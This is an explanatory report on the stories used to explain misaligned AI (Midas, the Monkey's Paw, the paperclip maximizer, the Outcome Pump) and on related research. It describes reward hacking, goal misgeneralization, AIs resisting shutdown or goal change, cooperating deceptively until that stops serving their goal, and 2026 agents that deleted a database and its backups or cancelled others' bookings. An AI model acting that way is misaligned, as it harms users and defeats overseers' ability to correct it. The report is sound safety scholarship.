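# The paperclip maximizer, King Midas and other stories used to explain misaligned AI

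## What the stories are meant to show

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the goals their makers and users intend. A misaligned system pursues other goals, and may do so very competently. People who worry about such systems have often used stories to explain why, and four stories are especially common.

The oldest of these stories is the wish story, in which a request is granted exactly as worded and the result is a disaster. King Midas asks that everything he touches turn to gold, and his food and his daughter turn to gold too. Tales of genies follow the same pattern, as does the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom fetches water until the house floods. The mathematician Norbert Wiener gave the warning behind these tales in 1960. In December 2026, the computer scientist Toby Walsh used Midas in *AI's 'King Midas' problem* to describe a poorly thought-out prompt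 given to an advanced AI.

The paperclip maximizer, from 2003, is an imagined superintelligence, an intellect far better than the best humans in practically every field. Its only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It turns the Earth and everyone on it into paperclips, though it bears people no ill will.

In the evolution story, natural selection favored organisms with high inclusive genetic fitness, which is how well an organism passes on its genes through its own offspring and those of its relatives. It produced humans, who like sex and invented contraception so they could have it without conceiving children.

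The corporation story is about an institution that already exists. A company may keep pursuing profit in ways that harm a river or its own customers, even if hardly anyone who works there wants that.

### A robot that collects dirt

A more ordinary machine can illustrate the definitions. In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their AI textbook, Russell and Norvig (1995) imagined a cleaning agent scored on how much dirt it cleans up. They warned in a footnote that a clever agent would bring in a load of dirt each morning, clean it up quickly and earn a good score.

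The robot's *objective* is what its makers build, tell or train it to achieve. They often write it as a score for the robot to make as high as possible. Here the objective is the amount of dirt collected. The owner wants a clean floor, so the amount of dirt collected is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what she wants. The makers use it because weighing dirt is easier than judging how clean a floor is.

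An *optimizer* is any process that searches among options for those that score highest on some measure. A robot that compares possible routes and takes the dirtiest one is an optimizer. So is the training process that repeatedly adjusts the robot's software and keeps the changes that raise the score. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses the word more strictly, for a system that runs such a search internally and scores the options against an objective represented within the system. Under this definition, a bottle cap is not an optimizer, even though it keeps water in very well, because the person who designed it did the optimizing.

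When the robot carries dirt into the house, it is *reward hacking*, which means scoring well in a way its designers did not want. The cause is *goal misspecification*, also called outer misalignment, in which the stated objective leaves out or misstates what the designers want.

*Inner misalignment* is a different fault, in which training rewards one goal but the trained system pursues another. If the makers trained the robot only in houses where the dirt was on the rugs, it may have learned to clean rugs. In a house with clean rugs and muddy tiles, it would then clean the rugs all day and collect almost nothing. It would do badly even by the makers' own score, so correcting the score would not help.

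### Five claims

Arguments about misaligned AI tend to run together five claims that a person could accept or reject more or less separately:

1. A stated objective omits things people care about.
2. Intelligence does not by itself supply good goals. This is the *orthogonality thesis*.
3. Most goals give a capable agent reasons to gain resources and resist change. This is *instrumental convergence*.
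4. Training a system on a goal need not give it that goal.
5. A capable system may be hard to correct once it is running.

Stuart Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, explains in mathematical terms why it matters what an objective leaves out. If a system can alter *n* features of the world but its objective mentions only *k* of them, an optimizer will often push the remaining *n* − *k* to extreme values, because doing so may raise the score a little and nothing in the score counts against it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way. Its designers can add a penalty for breaking vases, but the robot could also damage electrical sockets or walls, and nobody can list in advance everything it should avoid.

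An incomplete objective can still be harmless. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) gives the example of a household robot with three rooms to clean. If a clean attic is worth 1 to the owner, a clean bedroom 1.5 and a clean kitchen 3, but the robot's proxy score only counts rooms, the robot will choose the attic and bedroom (two rooms, worth 2.5) over the kitchen (one room, worth 3), while the owner would prefer the kitchen. If the kitchen is worth only 2, the same score never reverses the owner's preference between any two sets of rooms. Hacking is possible in this setting exactly when the proxy and the true value rank some pair of options in opposite orders. Russell raised a broader doubt when he told the Future of Life Institute that what people ask for is evidence of what they want but doesn't settle the matter. A machine built on that principle would consider how Midas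 lived before acting on his wish.

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Nick Bostrom argued that greater intelligence need not make a robot see that hoarding dirt is pointless. He used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. Such skill can serve any goal, so a more intelligent robot would find better ways to collect dirt. His orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Some philosophers hold that a mind that fully grasped moral truth would feel bound by it. Bostrom answered that a system could plan superbly while lacking whatever faculty is needed to grasp moral truth.

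A simpler doubt is that the orthogonality thesis covers only what is possible in principle. Bostrom himself noted that it does not make any given goal easy to install in practice. It also does not predict which goals the systems that companies actually build will have. Bostrom did guess that an AI with a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, would be easier to create than one with human-like values, but someone could accept the thesis without accepting this guess about engineering.

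A robot built to collect dirt collects none while it is switched off, and it will collect less if its owner changes its objective to reward quiet. Its present objective therefore gives it a reason to prevent both, even if nobody gave it a wish to survive. This is an example of instrumental convergence. Bostrom applied the same reasoning to self-preservation, keeping one's final goals, and acquiring more intelligence, better technology and more resources. A modest goal offers less protection than it seems to. An agent with the goal of making 32 paperclips could use spare resources to check repeatedly that it had really made 32, as long as checking didn't interfere with anything it valued.

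The doubts concern the step from "this would help" to "the agent will go after it". Bostrom allowed that agents may not find it worthwhile to seize more resources if they lack very cheap technology or have rivals as strong as themselves. *Instrumental convergence is incoherent* (Arepo, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, goes much further. It suggests that the usual definitions may be too murky to have predicted anything, and groups the idea with other predictions made before there was evidence, which have a poor record. "Murky" seems harsh on Bostrom's own wording, which is clear enough about what would be useful to an agent, but it is fairer when people treat that wording as a prediction about a particular machine.

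Experiments support the claim that training an agent on a goal need not instil that goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that learned to visit colored spheres in the correct order alongside an expert bot that already knew the order. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that always took a wrong order, the agent followed the new bot, skilfully avoiding obstacles while accumulating penalties that it could observe. Its training had rewarded only the correct order. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) cites a similar case, in which an agent rewarded only for collecting a coin learned to head for the end of the level instead. In both cases, two goals fitted the training equally well, so the designers could not tell from a high score which one the agent had learned.

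More varied training can prevent this kind of failure, but only if someone knows which situations the training lacks. In another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent had to gather apples while monsters chased it, and could pick up shields for protection. Agents trained on episodes of 25 steps, when monsters were almost always present, kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps had experienced stretches without monsters, and they behaved as intended.

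A second caution is that "goal" can mean two things. Shah and colleagues use it for behavior that looks like competent pursuit of something, whether or not the system has an inner desire or representation. Hubinger and colleagues had a stronger possibility in mind, a trained system that itself searches for ways to achieve its own objective. *The Veto Variable* (2026) separates the two with good reason, since a system with the stronger kind of goal might conceal it. The sphere and apple examples are evidence for the weaker kind.

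The claim about correction concerns systems that can foresee an attempt to switch them off and act to prevent it, unlike a household robot that its owner can pick up. If instrumental convergence holds, such a system has a reason to keep both its goal and its freedom to act. Bostrom pointed out that an agent may cooperate for as long as cooperation serves its goal and stop once it does not, so a record of good conduct is weak reassurance. The goal does not have to be strange, since according to *The Veto Variable*, a system has an incentive to escape human override whatever objective it has actually acquired.

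However, designers have some say in whether a system resists correction. A robot that is unsure what its owner wants, and believes she knows better, has a reason to let her switch it off. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues pointed to related research in which a machine and a person work together toward the person's goals, but they thought practical systems with a rich enough model of people were still a long way off. Some capable systems may therefore resist correction while others do not, depending largely on how they are designed.

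This report judges the four stories by these five claims. A story *carries the argument* if a listener who understands it comes away with the claim it was meant to show. A story can fail this test even when the listener follows the plot. *AIs as Modern Genies*, a September 2026 essay by Schneier and Raghavan, retold Midas to show that nobody can set out every restriction on a wish in advance. One reader commented that of course Midas could have done so, by wishing that only the rocks he touched would turn to gold. That reader had taken the story as advice about wording.

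### Illustration, analogy and forecast

Many disagreements over these stories are about what purpose a story serves. An *illustration* makes a claim easier to understand but adds no support to it. Amodei and colleagues introduce their office-cleaning robot as fictional and use it "for concreteness". A critic who objects that no firm would sell a robot that hides from people who might report a mess misses the purpose of the example, but could fairly object that it illustrates the wrong problem.

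An *analogy offered as evidence* has to meet a higher standard than an illustration. It is used to argue that because something happened in one case, it can or probably will happen in another, and that argument is only as strong as the similarity between the two cases. The evolution story is often used this way, though Hubinger and colleagues qualify it in a footnote, calling it "an evocative analogy" that they do not expect to survive intense scrutiny and also, to some extent, an existence proof. As an existence proof, the human case shows that one optimizer can produce another with different aims. It does not show how often training neural networks will do so. Every difference between natural selection and machine training matters to that question, though none of them weakens the story as an illustration.

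A *forecast* says what will happen, sometimes on a condition. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns about the dangers of advanced AI, forecasts in *The Problem* (2024) that if someone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade, the result will be an unprecedented catastrophe. People can dispute this by arguing about probabilities and, in time, by pointing to events. Whether the accompanying example is far-fetched matters little to whether the forecast is correct.

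The same story can serve more than one of these purposes. Bostrom's 2012 paper lists paperclips alongside grains of sand and the digits of pi as goals that a mind could conceivably have. Quanta Magazine (2020) told the paperclip story in two sentences, ending with the whole world as a paperclip factory, and then conceded that people might dismiss the scenario as a worry for the far future. That is an objection to the story as a forecast, but it doesn't affect the point about conceivable goals. Schneier and Raghavan put their wish stories next to actual events of 2026, including an AI agent that deleted a company's database and its backups during a routine task, and another that got someone into a full gym class by canceling other people's reservations. Unlike the Midas story, these incidents are evidence about AI agents, so they still matter to a reader who thinks the story is a poor guide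 to software.

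## Midas, the genie and the monkey's paw, 1960 to 2020

The best-known early use of wish stories to warn about computers began as a lecture on automation that Norbert Wiener gave in Chicago in December 1959. Wiener was the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. *Science* printed his text the following May. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) sets out to refute the popular view that a machine can produce only what people have put into it, and that people can therefore always step in and change what it does.

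His counterexample was a checkers program at IBM. It scored each possible move by adding up weighted factors, such as pieces gained and freedom to move, and adjusted the weights by reviewing past games. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat its programmer.

Wiener thought people could probably come to understand such machines, but perhaps too late. If an owner programs his bottle factory for maximum productivity, he may go bankrupt from making unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener also imagined a machine that learns from war games when to launch nuclear weapons. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points at the cost of the country's survival.

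Wiener follows these examples with his famous warning that we had better be sure "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". The first half of his sentence limits the warning to machines whose action is too fast and irrevocable for people to interfere usefully once it has started. An owner who sees the bottles piling up and can stop the line that afternoon does not need a perfect objective.

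Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who wrote the checkers program, published a refutation in *Science* that September. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic," he wrote (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He argued that a machine has no will and, apart from the odd malfunction, puts out only what has been put in. He said that any intentions it seems to have are either ones its programmer specified or ones derived from them by the programmer's rules.

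This restates the view Wiener was attacking and doesn't address his examples. The bottle factory ruins its owner by doing what he specified, without having a will or malfunctioning. Samuel's "subsidiary intentions" are also less reassuring than he made them sound, since a programmer who specifies the main goal may never think through what follows from it.

Samuel held to his position. In *Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he called AI "neither a myth nor a threat to man", and in *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (1981), he accused Wiener of an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation and judged his fears largely unjustified. He had a good case for the computers of those two decades. But Wiener was warning about machines that outrun human supervision, and probably few machines that did so at the time controlled anything important. The computer scientist Robert Fano, quoted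 in a magazine alongside the Wiener interview *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, compared a computer to a knife, which is dangerous in the hands of an irresponsible person, but the comparison doesn't fit the factory owner, who only wanted to sell bottles.

Wiener returned to the subject in *God and Golem, Inc.*, a short book of 1964 that told the tales at greater length. He gave their common theme as the literal-mindedness of magic, which "grants what you ask for, not what you should have asked for", and he expected learning machines to be literal-minded in the same way. He explained that ordinary wishes seldom end as badly as those in the tales because people usually pursue a goal by feedback, checking how each step turns out and turning back if they don't like it. They lose the chance to turn back if the feedback runs inside a machine that nobody can inspect until it has finished. Wiener said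 he would hate to ride in the first trial of a car steered by photoelectric devices unless it had a handle he could grab when it headed for a tree.

### What happens in the tales

In Ovid's *Metamorphoses*, the god Bacchus offers Midas a wish as thanks for looking after his old companion Silenus. Midas asks that whatever his body touches turn to gold. Bacchus regrets the choice but grants it. Midas is delighted with his golden twigs and apples until his bread hardens and his wine turns to liquid gold. When he admits his fault and begs for release, Bacchus tells him to wash in the river Pactolus, whose sands carry gold from then on.

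Retellings for AI usually leave out Midas's release from his wish. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021), he starves to death. The daughter who turns to gold is also a later addition, from Nathaniel Hawthorne's 1851 children's book, though Hawthorne let Midas undo the damage. Leaving out the release matters because Ovid's god lets Midas take back his wish when he asks. Without that, the mistake is irrevocable, as in Wiener's warning. Ovid's god also grants the wish despite understanding what Midas means, which weakens the later objection that a clever machine would understand what its owner meant.

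Many readers have taken the story of Midas as a lesson about greed. Aristotle did so in the *Politics*, where he uses Midas's greedy prayer to show that a man can have plenty of money and still die of hunger. Wanting less, the cure this reading suggests, would not fix an incomplete objective, because a modest objective can leave out just as much as a greedy one.

"The Monkey's Paw", a horror story that W. W. Jacobs published in 1902, makes this clearer because nobody in it is especially greedy. Mr. White wishes on a dried monkey's paw for £200 to pay off his house. The next day, a man from his son's factory reports that the machinery has killed the son and that the company is offering £200 in compensation. White's grieving wife makes him wish their son alive again. That night something knocks at the door, and White, terrified of what the machinery did to the body, uses the last wish before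 she can open it. Wiener called the visitor a ghost, but in Jacobs's version White fears a mangled living body. On that reading, the second wish also came true exactly as worded, since White didn't mention injuries. The story can also be read as a warning to leave fate alone, because a holy man enchanted the paw to show that fate rules people's lives.

In Goethe's 1797 poem "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", the apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water for a bath. The broom does the job well, but he has forgotten the word that stops it. He splits it with an axe, and both halves go on fetching water until the sorcerer comes home. The poem illustrates the difficulty of correcting a running system better than it illustrates a bad objective. Wiener's retelling leaves out the axe, and so loses an example of an attempted correction making things worse. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964),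 a feature for *Fortune*, used the story more broadly, putting the apprentice beside Frankenstein's monster as an example of the old fear that people's creations will overwhelm them.

Wiener also retold the story of the fisherman and the jinni from the *Arabian Nights*, which fits his theme worst of all because the fisherman makes no wish. The jinni has decided to kill whoever frees him, and the fisherman escapes by tricking him back into the jar.

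### The mother in the burning building

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, wrote a wish story without magic or malice, *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). It describes an "Outcome Pump", a device containing a tiny time machine. The user gives each possible outcome a probability of triggering a reset, which makes time start again. If heads has a 99% chance of reset and tails a 1% chance, a fair coin will come up tails 99 times in 100. The pump can make almost any physically possible outcome likely without understanding anything.

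A man in a wheelchair has this pump while his aged mother is trapped in a burning building. The pump does not take instructions in English, so he uses her photograph and the pump's scanners to identify her body, then sets the chance of reset to fall as she gets farther from the center of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air, which scores very well on his measure because it takes her far from the center.

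The pump has an Emergency Regret Button, and any future in which the user presses it is almost certain to reset. The button is an unreliable safeguard because the futures that remain include both those in which the user is satisfied and those in which something stops him from reaching it, such as the flaming beam that falls on him in the story.

Suppose he tries again and forbids explosions. His mother now falls from a second-story window and breaks her neck. He could forbid falls too, but each clause blocks only a route he has already thought of. He objects to the explosion because he foresees that it would kill her, and he wants her to be alive, healthy and not terrified. He would accept the death of the family dog to save her, though he would rather avoid it. Each new clause records one of his judgments, but the pump still can't make such judgments itself. Yudkowsky concluded that "There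 is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." He thought such a morality has a finite but very long description.

He mocked a real attempt at careful wording, the Open-Source Wish Project's draft of a wish for immortality, which set the speed of healing in standard deviations above the average and capped illness at fifteen days in any year. The reader who wanted Midas to gild only rocks was also trying to fix a wish by rewording it, but the new wording would still have covered the stone walls of his palace. A 2012 retelling, *Value is complex and fragile*, illustrated the problem more lightly with instructions for baking a cake that begin by ruling out squid, gamma radiation and Toyotas.

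Yudkowsky argued that people overlook such outcomes because they never consider plans they would find horrible. Some early biologists, for example, expected that selection for small populations would produce animals that held back from breeding. When researchers selected for small populations in the laboratory, they got animals that ate the young. This case is better evidence than the burning building because it really happened and wasn't invented as a story.

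In the story, a badly chosen measure can do little harm or be fatal, depending on how hard the pump pushes. Suppose that without the pump, firefighters have a 1 in 10 chance of carrying the mother to the sidewalk, and an explosion has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of throwing her farther. If the chance of a reset is 99% when she ends up on the sidewalk and 1% when she ends up farther away, the pump makes the explosion 99 times more likely relative to the rescue, but the rescue is still about a thousand times more likely. If the chance of a reset at the sidewalk is 99.9999999% instead, the explosion becomes roughly 10,000 times more likely than the rescue.

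In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to the essay because people were citing it as proof that he had expected superintelligent machines to have trouble understanding human values. He said the essay was about how much information those values contain. The amount matters because a designer must get that information into the machine's goals, and a machine could understand human values without adopting them as its goals.

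### Russell's King Midas problem

The article *Edge instantiation* shows the role of hard optimization more clearly, using an AI whose goal is to produce smiles. The AI makes the smallest possible smiling faces so that it can fit in more of them. Many things count as a smile, and an ambiguous instruction alone might produce any of them, but a maximizer tends to pick one at the extreme edge of that range, far from what anyone had in mind.

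The article builds on a point Russell made about the variables an objective leaves out. He made it on the website Edge in November 2014, in a discussion of *The Myth Of AI*, a talk by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier. Lanier had argued that the mythology around AI distracts people from real dangers. If cheap drones are killing people, he said, it makes little difference whether teenagers or an algorithm sent them, and society should deal with the drones. Russell compared his own point to the stories of the genie, the sorcerer's apprentice and King Midas, in which "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". This is a different kind of harm from Lanier's example, because the drones are sent to kill people, whereas Midas does not set out to harm anyone.

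Russell later called this the "King Midas problem" in talks, in interviews and in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He also told a household version, in which a robot has to feed hungry children, finds the refrigerator empty and notices the cat. It does not know that the cat's sentimental value outweighs its nutritional value, so it cooks the cat. Unlike the Midas story, this one gave Russell a reason for optimism. He argued in a 2017 TED talk that one news report of such an incident would destroy the market for household robots, so companies have a strong incentive to teach their machines human values early. That incentive is weaker when the harm is slow or falls on someone other than the customer.

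Russell's remedy is to stop building our goals into computers and have them work out those goals by observing what we do, according to the summary in Preposterous Universe's *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans*. In the book, he turns this into three principles: the machine's only aim is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and it learns about them from human behavior.

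The robot's uncertainty gives it a reason to ask before acting. Suppose it estimates a 90% chance that its dinner plan is worth 10 to the owner and a 10% chance that it is worth −50. If it goes ahead, the expected value to her is 9 − 5 = 4. If it asks first and she vetoes the plan in the bad case, the expected value is 9. The same reasoning gives the robot grounds to let her switch it off. A robot that was certain of its plan would gain nothing by asking.

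This result depends on the owner's judgment. If she also turned down 60% of the good plans, asking would be worth only 3.6, and the robot would do better to go ahead without asking. The robot must also start out treating "she loves the cat" as a possibility, or it may become confident of something false. People's behavior is poor evidence of what they want when they act on impulse or by mistake. Still, the remedy addresses the problem in the wish story. The owner no longer has to get the whole wish right in advance, and she stays involved after the machine has started, as with Wiener's handle in the car.

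### A theorem about incomplete objectives

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, both at Berkeley, presented a mathematical version of the Midas problem at a conference in December 2020. In their model, a person cares about *L* features of the world, and a robot's objective mentions only *J* of them, with *J* smaller than *L*. The main assumptions are:

- The person prefers more of each feature, other things being equal.
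- The features compete for limited resources.
- The robot's objective rises with every feature it mentions, and it never changes.
- The robot keeps improving its score until it reaches, or comes arbitrarily close to, the highest possible score.
- An unmentioned feature can fall very low.

They also require that, for every level of value *u*, the set of feasible states worth at least *u* to the person be compact. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or worth less than *u*.

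Under these assumptions, the robot eventually leaves the person below any chosen level of value *u*, provided that an unmentioned feature can fall far enough. Among all feasible states worth at least *u*, there is one where the robot scores highest. From there, the robot can still raise its score by taking a little more from an unmentioned feature and spending it on a mentioned one, so its best state must be worth less than *u*. The theorem also shows that, without the technical condition, the guarantee fails for some incomplete objectives.

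Suppose a household robot has 12 hours a day to divide among cleaning (*a*), cooking (*b*) and looking after the cat (*c*). The true value to the owner is ln *a* + ln *b* + ln *c*, so each extra hour on a task adds less than the one before. The robot's proxy is ln *a* + ln *b*, because its makers forgot to include the cat. It starts with two hours on each task and six hours idle.

| Cleaning | Cooking | Cat | Proxy score | True value |
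|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.39 | 2.08 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 3.22 | 3.91 |
| 5.9 | 5.9 | 0.2 | 3.55 | 1.94 |
| 5.99 | 5.99 | 0.02 | 3.58 | −0.33 |

At first the robot uses its idle hours, and the owner is much better off. Once those hours run out, it can clean and cook more only by taking time from the cat. By the third row the owner is worse off than when she started. Between the third and fourth rows the proxy rises by just 0.03 while the true value falls by more than 2, and as *c* approaches zero the true value falls without limit. (To match the theorem exactly, one treats ln *a*, ln *b* and ln *c* as the three features, since the logarithm of a number near zero can be as low as one likes.)

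Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same rise and fall in a model of a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they include only the first two in the objective because these are easier to measure. Total value rises, levels off and then drops. In their model this eventually happens whichever two features the designers choose. A company that judged the system by its early results would think the objective was a good one.

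The theorem's result depends on its assumptions. If the cat always takes up at least one of the robot's 12 hours, *c* cannot fall below 1, and the robot ends at (5.5, 5.5, 1). The true value there is 3.41, well above the starting point, so the incomplete objective is imperfect but still leads to an improvement. The result also requires that the robot never stop optimizing and that the owner never change the robot's objective.

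The paper offers two remedies. One is to prevent unmentioned features from falling very low, while the robot optimizes as hard as before. If the robot has to leave every unmentioned feature as it found it, it will stop at (5, 5, 2), with a value of 3.91. This restriction is easy to impose in an example where only the cat was forgotten, but much harder when nobody has a list of what the robot should leave alone.

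The other remedy is for the owner to keep revising the objective. At (5, 5, 2), an extra hour with the cat is worth more to her than an extra hour of cleaning, so she tells the robot to balance those two and leave cooking alone. It moves to (3.5, 5, 3.5), worth 4.11. She then has it balance cleaning and cooking, which gives (4.25, 4.25, 3.5), worth 4.15. Further rounds approach the best possible division, (4, 4, 4), worth 4.16. She never has to write down everything she values at once. But the robot must not interfere when she changes its objective, and in the paper's version without fixed features, it must also change the world slowly enough for her to react. Wiener had raised both concerns in 1960.

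An objective can lead to catastrophe even if its makers left nothing out entirely. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider any fixed objective that scores outcomes, including one that a system learns from human ratings. Under their conditions, a sufficiently capable agent pursuing such an objective tends to cause a catastrophe unless its designer has supplied an impractically large amount of information about what people want. The danger comes from competence, since an untrained humanoid robot would just fall over. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces valuable results, much as the household robot does most good if it stops before it neglects the cat. Marklund and colleagues note that most known examples of reward hacking are benign, so their result is a warning about much more capable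 systems.

### What the wish story leaves out

Wish stories illustrate the claim that a stated objective leaves out things people care about. "The Monkey's Paw" and the burning building do this better than Midas, because greed doesn't explain what goes wrong in them. Within its assumptions, the theorem supports the claim in a way that no story could.

These stories contain very little instrumental convergence. Midas's touch does not protect itself or try to spread, and the broom never hides from the axe. The household robot takes hours from the cat because time is useful for other things, which is part of the idea, but it does nothing to secure more time or to stay switched on. The closest example is the beam that falls on the man before he can press the Regret Button, but the pump does not plan this. It only makes futures in which nobody presses the button more likely.

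The wish stories leave out the claim about training. In each of them, the power that grants the wish pursues the wish it received. Nobody asks for gold and gets a touch that turns things to silver because the two metals looked alike while the touch was learning. The agent that learned to follow an expert instead of visiting the spheres in order did fail in this way, even though its training objective was correct. Someone who knows only the wish stories may miss this and suppose that a complete and correct objective would be enough. Russell's remedy faces the same difficulty, because a designer who wants a machine to defer to human preferences must still find a way to train one that does.

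## The paperclip maximizer and its two meanings, 2003 to 2014

Unlike Midas's touch and the enchanted broom, the paperclip maximizer gathers resources and defends its goal. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued by email about such machines well before the earliest known mention of paperclips. In December 1998 Bostrom doubted that a superintelligence would have to be moral. He pointed out that some very intelligent people are wicked, and that a mind might recognize good and bad without caring about the difference. He therefore thought its designers should build in strong moral drives. Yudkowsky (1998) called this "exactly the wrong answer". He wanted designers to program an AI to seek correct answers, including moral ones, and he expected any attempt to install particular values to go wrong.

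Three months later, another correspondent could not see why a superintelligence would worry about something as mundane as its supply of atoms. Bostrom replied that if it was even slightly better off with the atoms, everyone could end up dead. These emails already contain rough versions of instrumental convergence and the orthogonality thesis. Yudkowsky later changed his mind about the orthogonality thesis.

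The earliest known mention of paperclips as an AI's goal is in a message Yudkowsky sent on 11 March 2003 to the Extropians list, a mailing list for enthusiasts of radical future technology. He wrote that he would be less disturbed if the hostile AIs he had in mind had any of the qualities under discussion other than "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". He mentioned paperclips only in passing and did not explain how an AI would come to have this goal.

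### Bostrom's two uses of the example

Bostrom did offer a very short explanation that summer. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003), a six-page paper for a conference in Baden-Baden, used paperclips twice, for different purposes.

Paperclips first appear in Bostrom's list of ways in which superintelligence would differ from other technologies. He argued that artificial minds need not have human motives. One might serve humanity with no wish to rebel, while another might want only to make as many paperclips as possible and "would resist with all its might any attempt to alter this goal". He chose paperclips because they are arbitrary, and his point doesn't depend on where the goal came from.

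Bostrom returns to the example when he discusses what could go wrong. A well-meaning team of programmers building a superintelligence makes "a big mistake in designing its goal system", and the superintelligence turns first the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories. The paper doesn't describe the mistake or mention a manufacturer who asked for paperclips and got too many, though readers have often added one. Bostrom also considers a subtler failure possible, a world that looks desirable to us now but has irreversibly lost something essential to human flourishing. He ends the passage with the moral of a wish story, that we should be careful what we wish for.

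The paper also explains why a superintelligence would keep its top goal. An agent judges every option, including changing its goal, by the goal it has at the time. Suppose a paperclip maximizer expects to make a billion paperclips if it stays as it is and a thousand if it turns itself into a lover of poetry. It will refuse the change, even though the poetry lover would not regret it.

Bostrom offered this as good news. A superintelligence that starts out friendly will not deliberately stop being friendly, much as a real friend would not choose to become someone who wanted to hurt you. He limited the argument to agents with a clear top goal. He doubted that people have one, but recommended building superintelligences that do. By the same reasoning, a superintelligence with a bad goal would keep it, so the designers' first attempt matters a great deal. In his 2012 paper, Bostrom listed exceptions.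 For example, an agent might adopt a new final goal so that potential partners will trust it, or drop part of a goal because storing it takes more resources than it is worth.

A paperclip maximizer could work out what its makers meant, but it would act on that knowledge only if doing so produced more paperclips. A common objection to the story is that a superintelligence would know its makers' intentions, a point Bostrom had made himself in 2003. He wrote that people could reduce the risk from bad wording by asking the machine to work out the real intention behind a request, or to estimate what they would want after long and careful thought. He immediately added that designers must not be complacent about the machine's top goal.

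In the paper that introduced the scenario to academic readers, Bostrom concluded that humanity should build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". He thought it would probably arrive sooner or later whatever anyone did, and that it could then protect people from other dangers, such as weapons made with advanced nanotechnology. Suppose, with invented numbers, that superintelligence carries a 20% risk of catastrophe and nanotechnology a 10% risk. The total risk is 20% if superintelligence comes first and removes the other danger, but 1 − (0.9 × 0.8) = 28% if nanotechnology comes first, because people must then survive both.

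This argument for haste assumes that delay would not make superintelligence safer. If the extra years cut the risk from superintelligence to 10%, the total risk when nanotechnology comes first is 1 − (0.9 × 0.9) = 19%, and waiting is slightly better.

### The squiggle maximizer

Fifteen years later, Yudkowsky gave a different account of the example's purpose. In the podcast transcript published as MIRI's *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on AI* (2018), Harris asked whether the thought experiment came from Bostrom. "As far as I know, it's me," Yudkowsky answered, though he allowed that it could still be Bostrom. He remembered responding to someone who thought that people shouldn't constrain minds smarter than themselves, because whatever those minds made would be worthwhile. He worried that an AI would end up with a "randomly rolled utility function" (a rule for scoring outcomes) that happened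 to score a tiny molecular shape resembling a paperclip highest.

The molecules are tiny because smaller paperclips give a higher count from the same amount of matter. If a paperclip-shaped molecule of 10,000 carbon atoms counts as much as an ordinary one-gram paperclip, a gram of matter makes either one paperclip or about five quintillion, so a maximizer will make the molecules. Yudkowsky meant that nobody had asked for them. The makers try to give the system a sensible goal, but this turns out to be technically difficult, and the system ends up with a goal that is worthless even to someone with a very generous idea of what could be valuable.

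He complained that people had distorted this into a story about a paperclip factory whose AI takes over the universe. He said the first general AI will come from a research laboratory that is trying to build one, and that the people there "are not dumb enough to tell their AI to make paperclips".

Editors on LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded, later rewrote its wiki entry to match. LessWrong's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly “Paperclip maximizer”)* now explains that many readers took the story to be about people giving an AI the wrong goal, whereas the intended lesson was inner misalignment. The edit history in LessWrong's *Paperclip Maximizer* shows that the entry first credited Bostrom's 2003 paper, then conversations between Bostrom and Yudkowsky around 2003, and then Yudkowsky's message to the Extropians list. A copy of the entry catalogued as *Paperclip maximizer* (2022) still credits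 Bostrom. An editor also softened the new entry's flat statement of the original lesson to a report of what Yudkowsky "has since stated".

Critics of the new history argue from the 2003 texts. Yudkowsky's March message doesn't mention molecules or a failed attempt to install another goal, and it doesn't suggest randomness. Bostrom's paper attributes the goal to a mistake in designing a goal system, which sounds much more like goal misspecification. Some critics suspect that Yudkowsky borrowed an example from Bostrom, perhaps from an unpublished draft, and later misremembered it. Others think the origin doesn't matter. They say the paperclip maximizer as most people know it is a useful idea with its own lesson, and that renaming the entry hides it.

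The dates alone don't show who thought of it first. The conference began on 28 July 2003, more than four months after Yudkowsky's message, but Bostrom must have written his paper some time before the conference. He cited Yudkowsky in it for two other things and credited nobody for the paperclips. Yudkowsky believes he described the molecular version in an even earlier message, and in February 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find it. No one appears to have publicly announced finding it.

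A search with the AI model Claude found no mention of paperclips before March 2003 on the Extropians list or on SL4, a mailing list that Yudkowsky started in 2000. But the search could have missed earlier messages. It dated the first paperclip discussion on SL4 to June 2004, although Yudkowsky (2004) had discussed a "paperclip optimization process" there on 15 February of that year.

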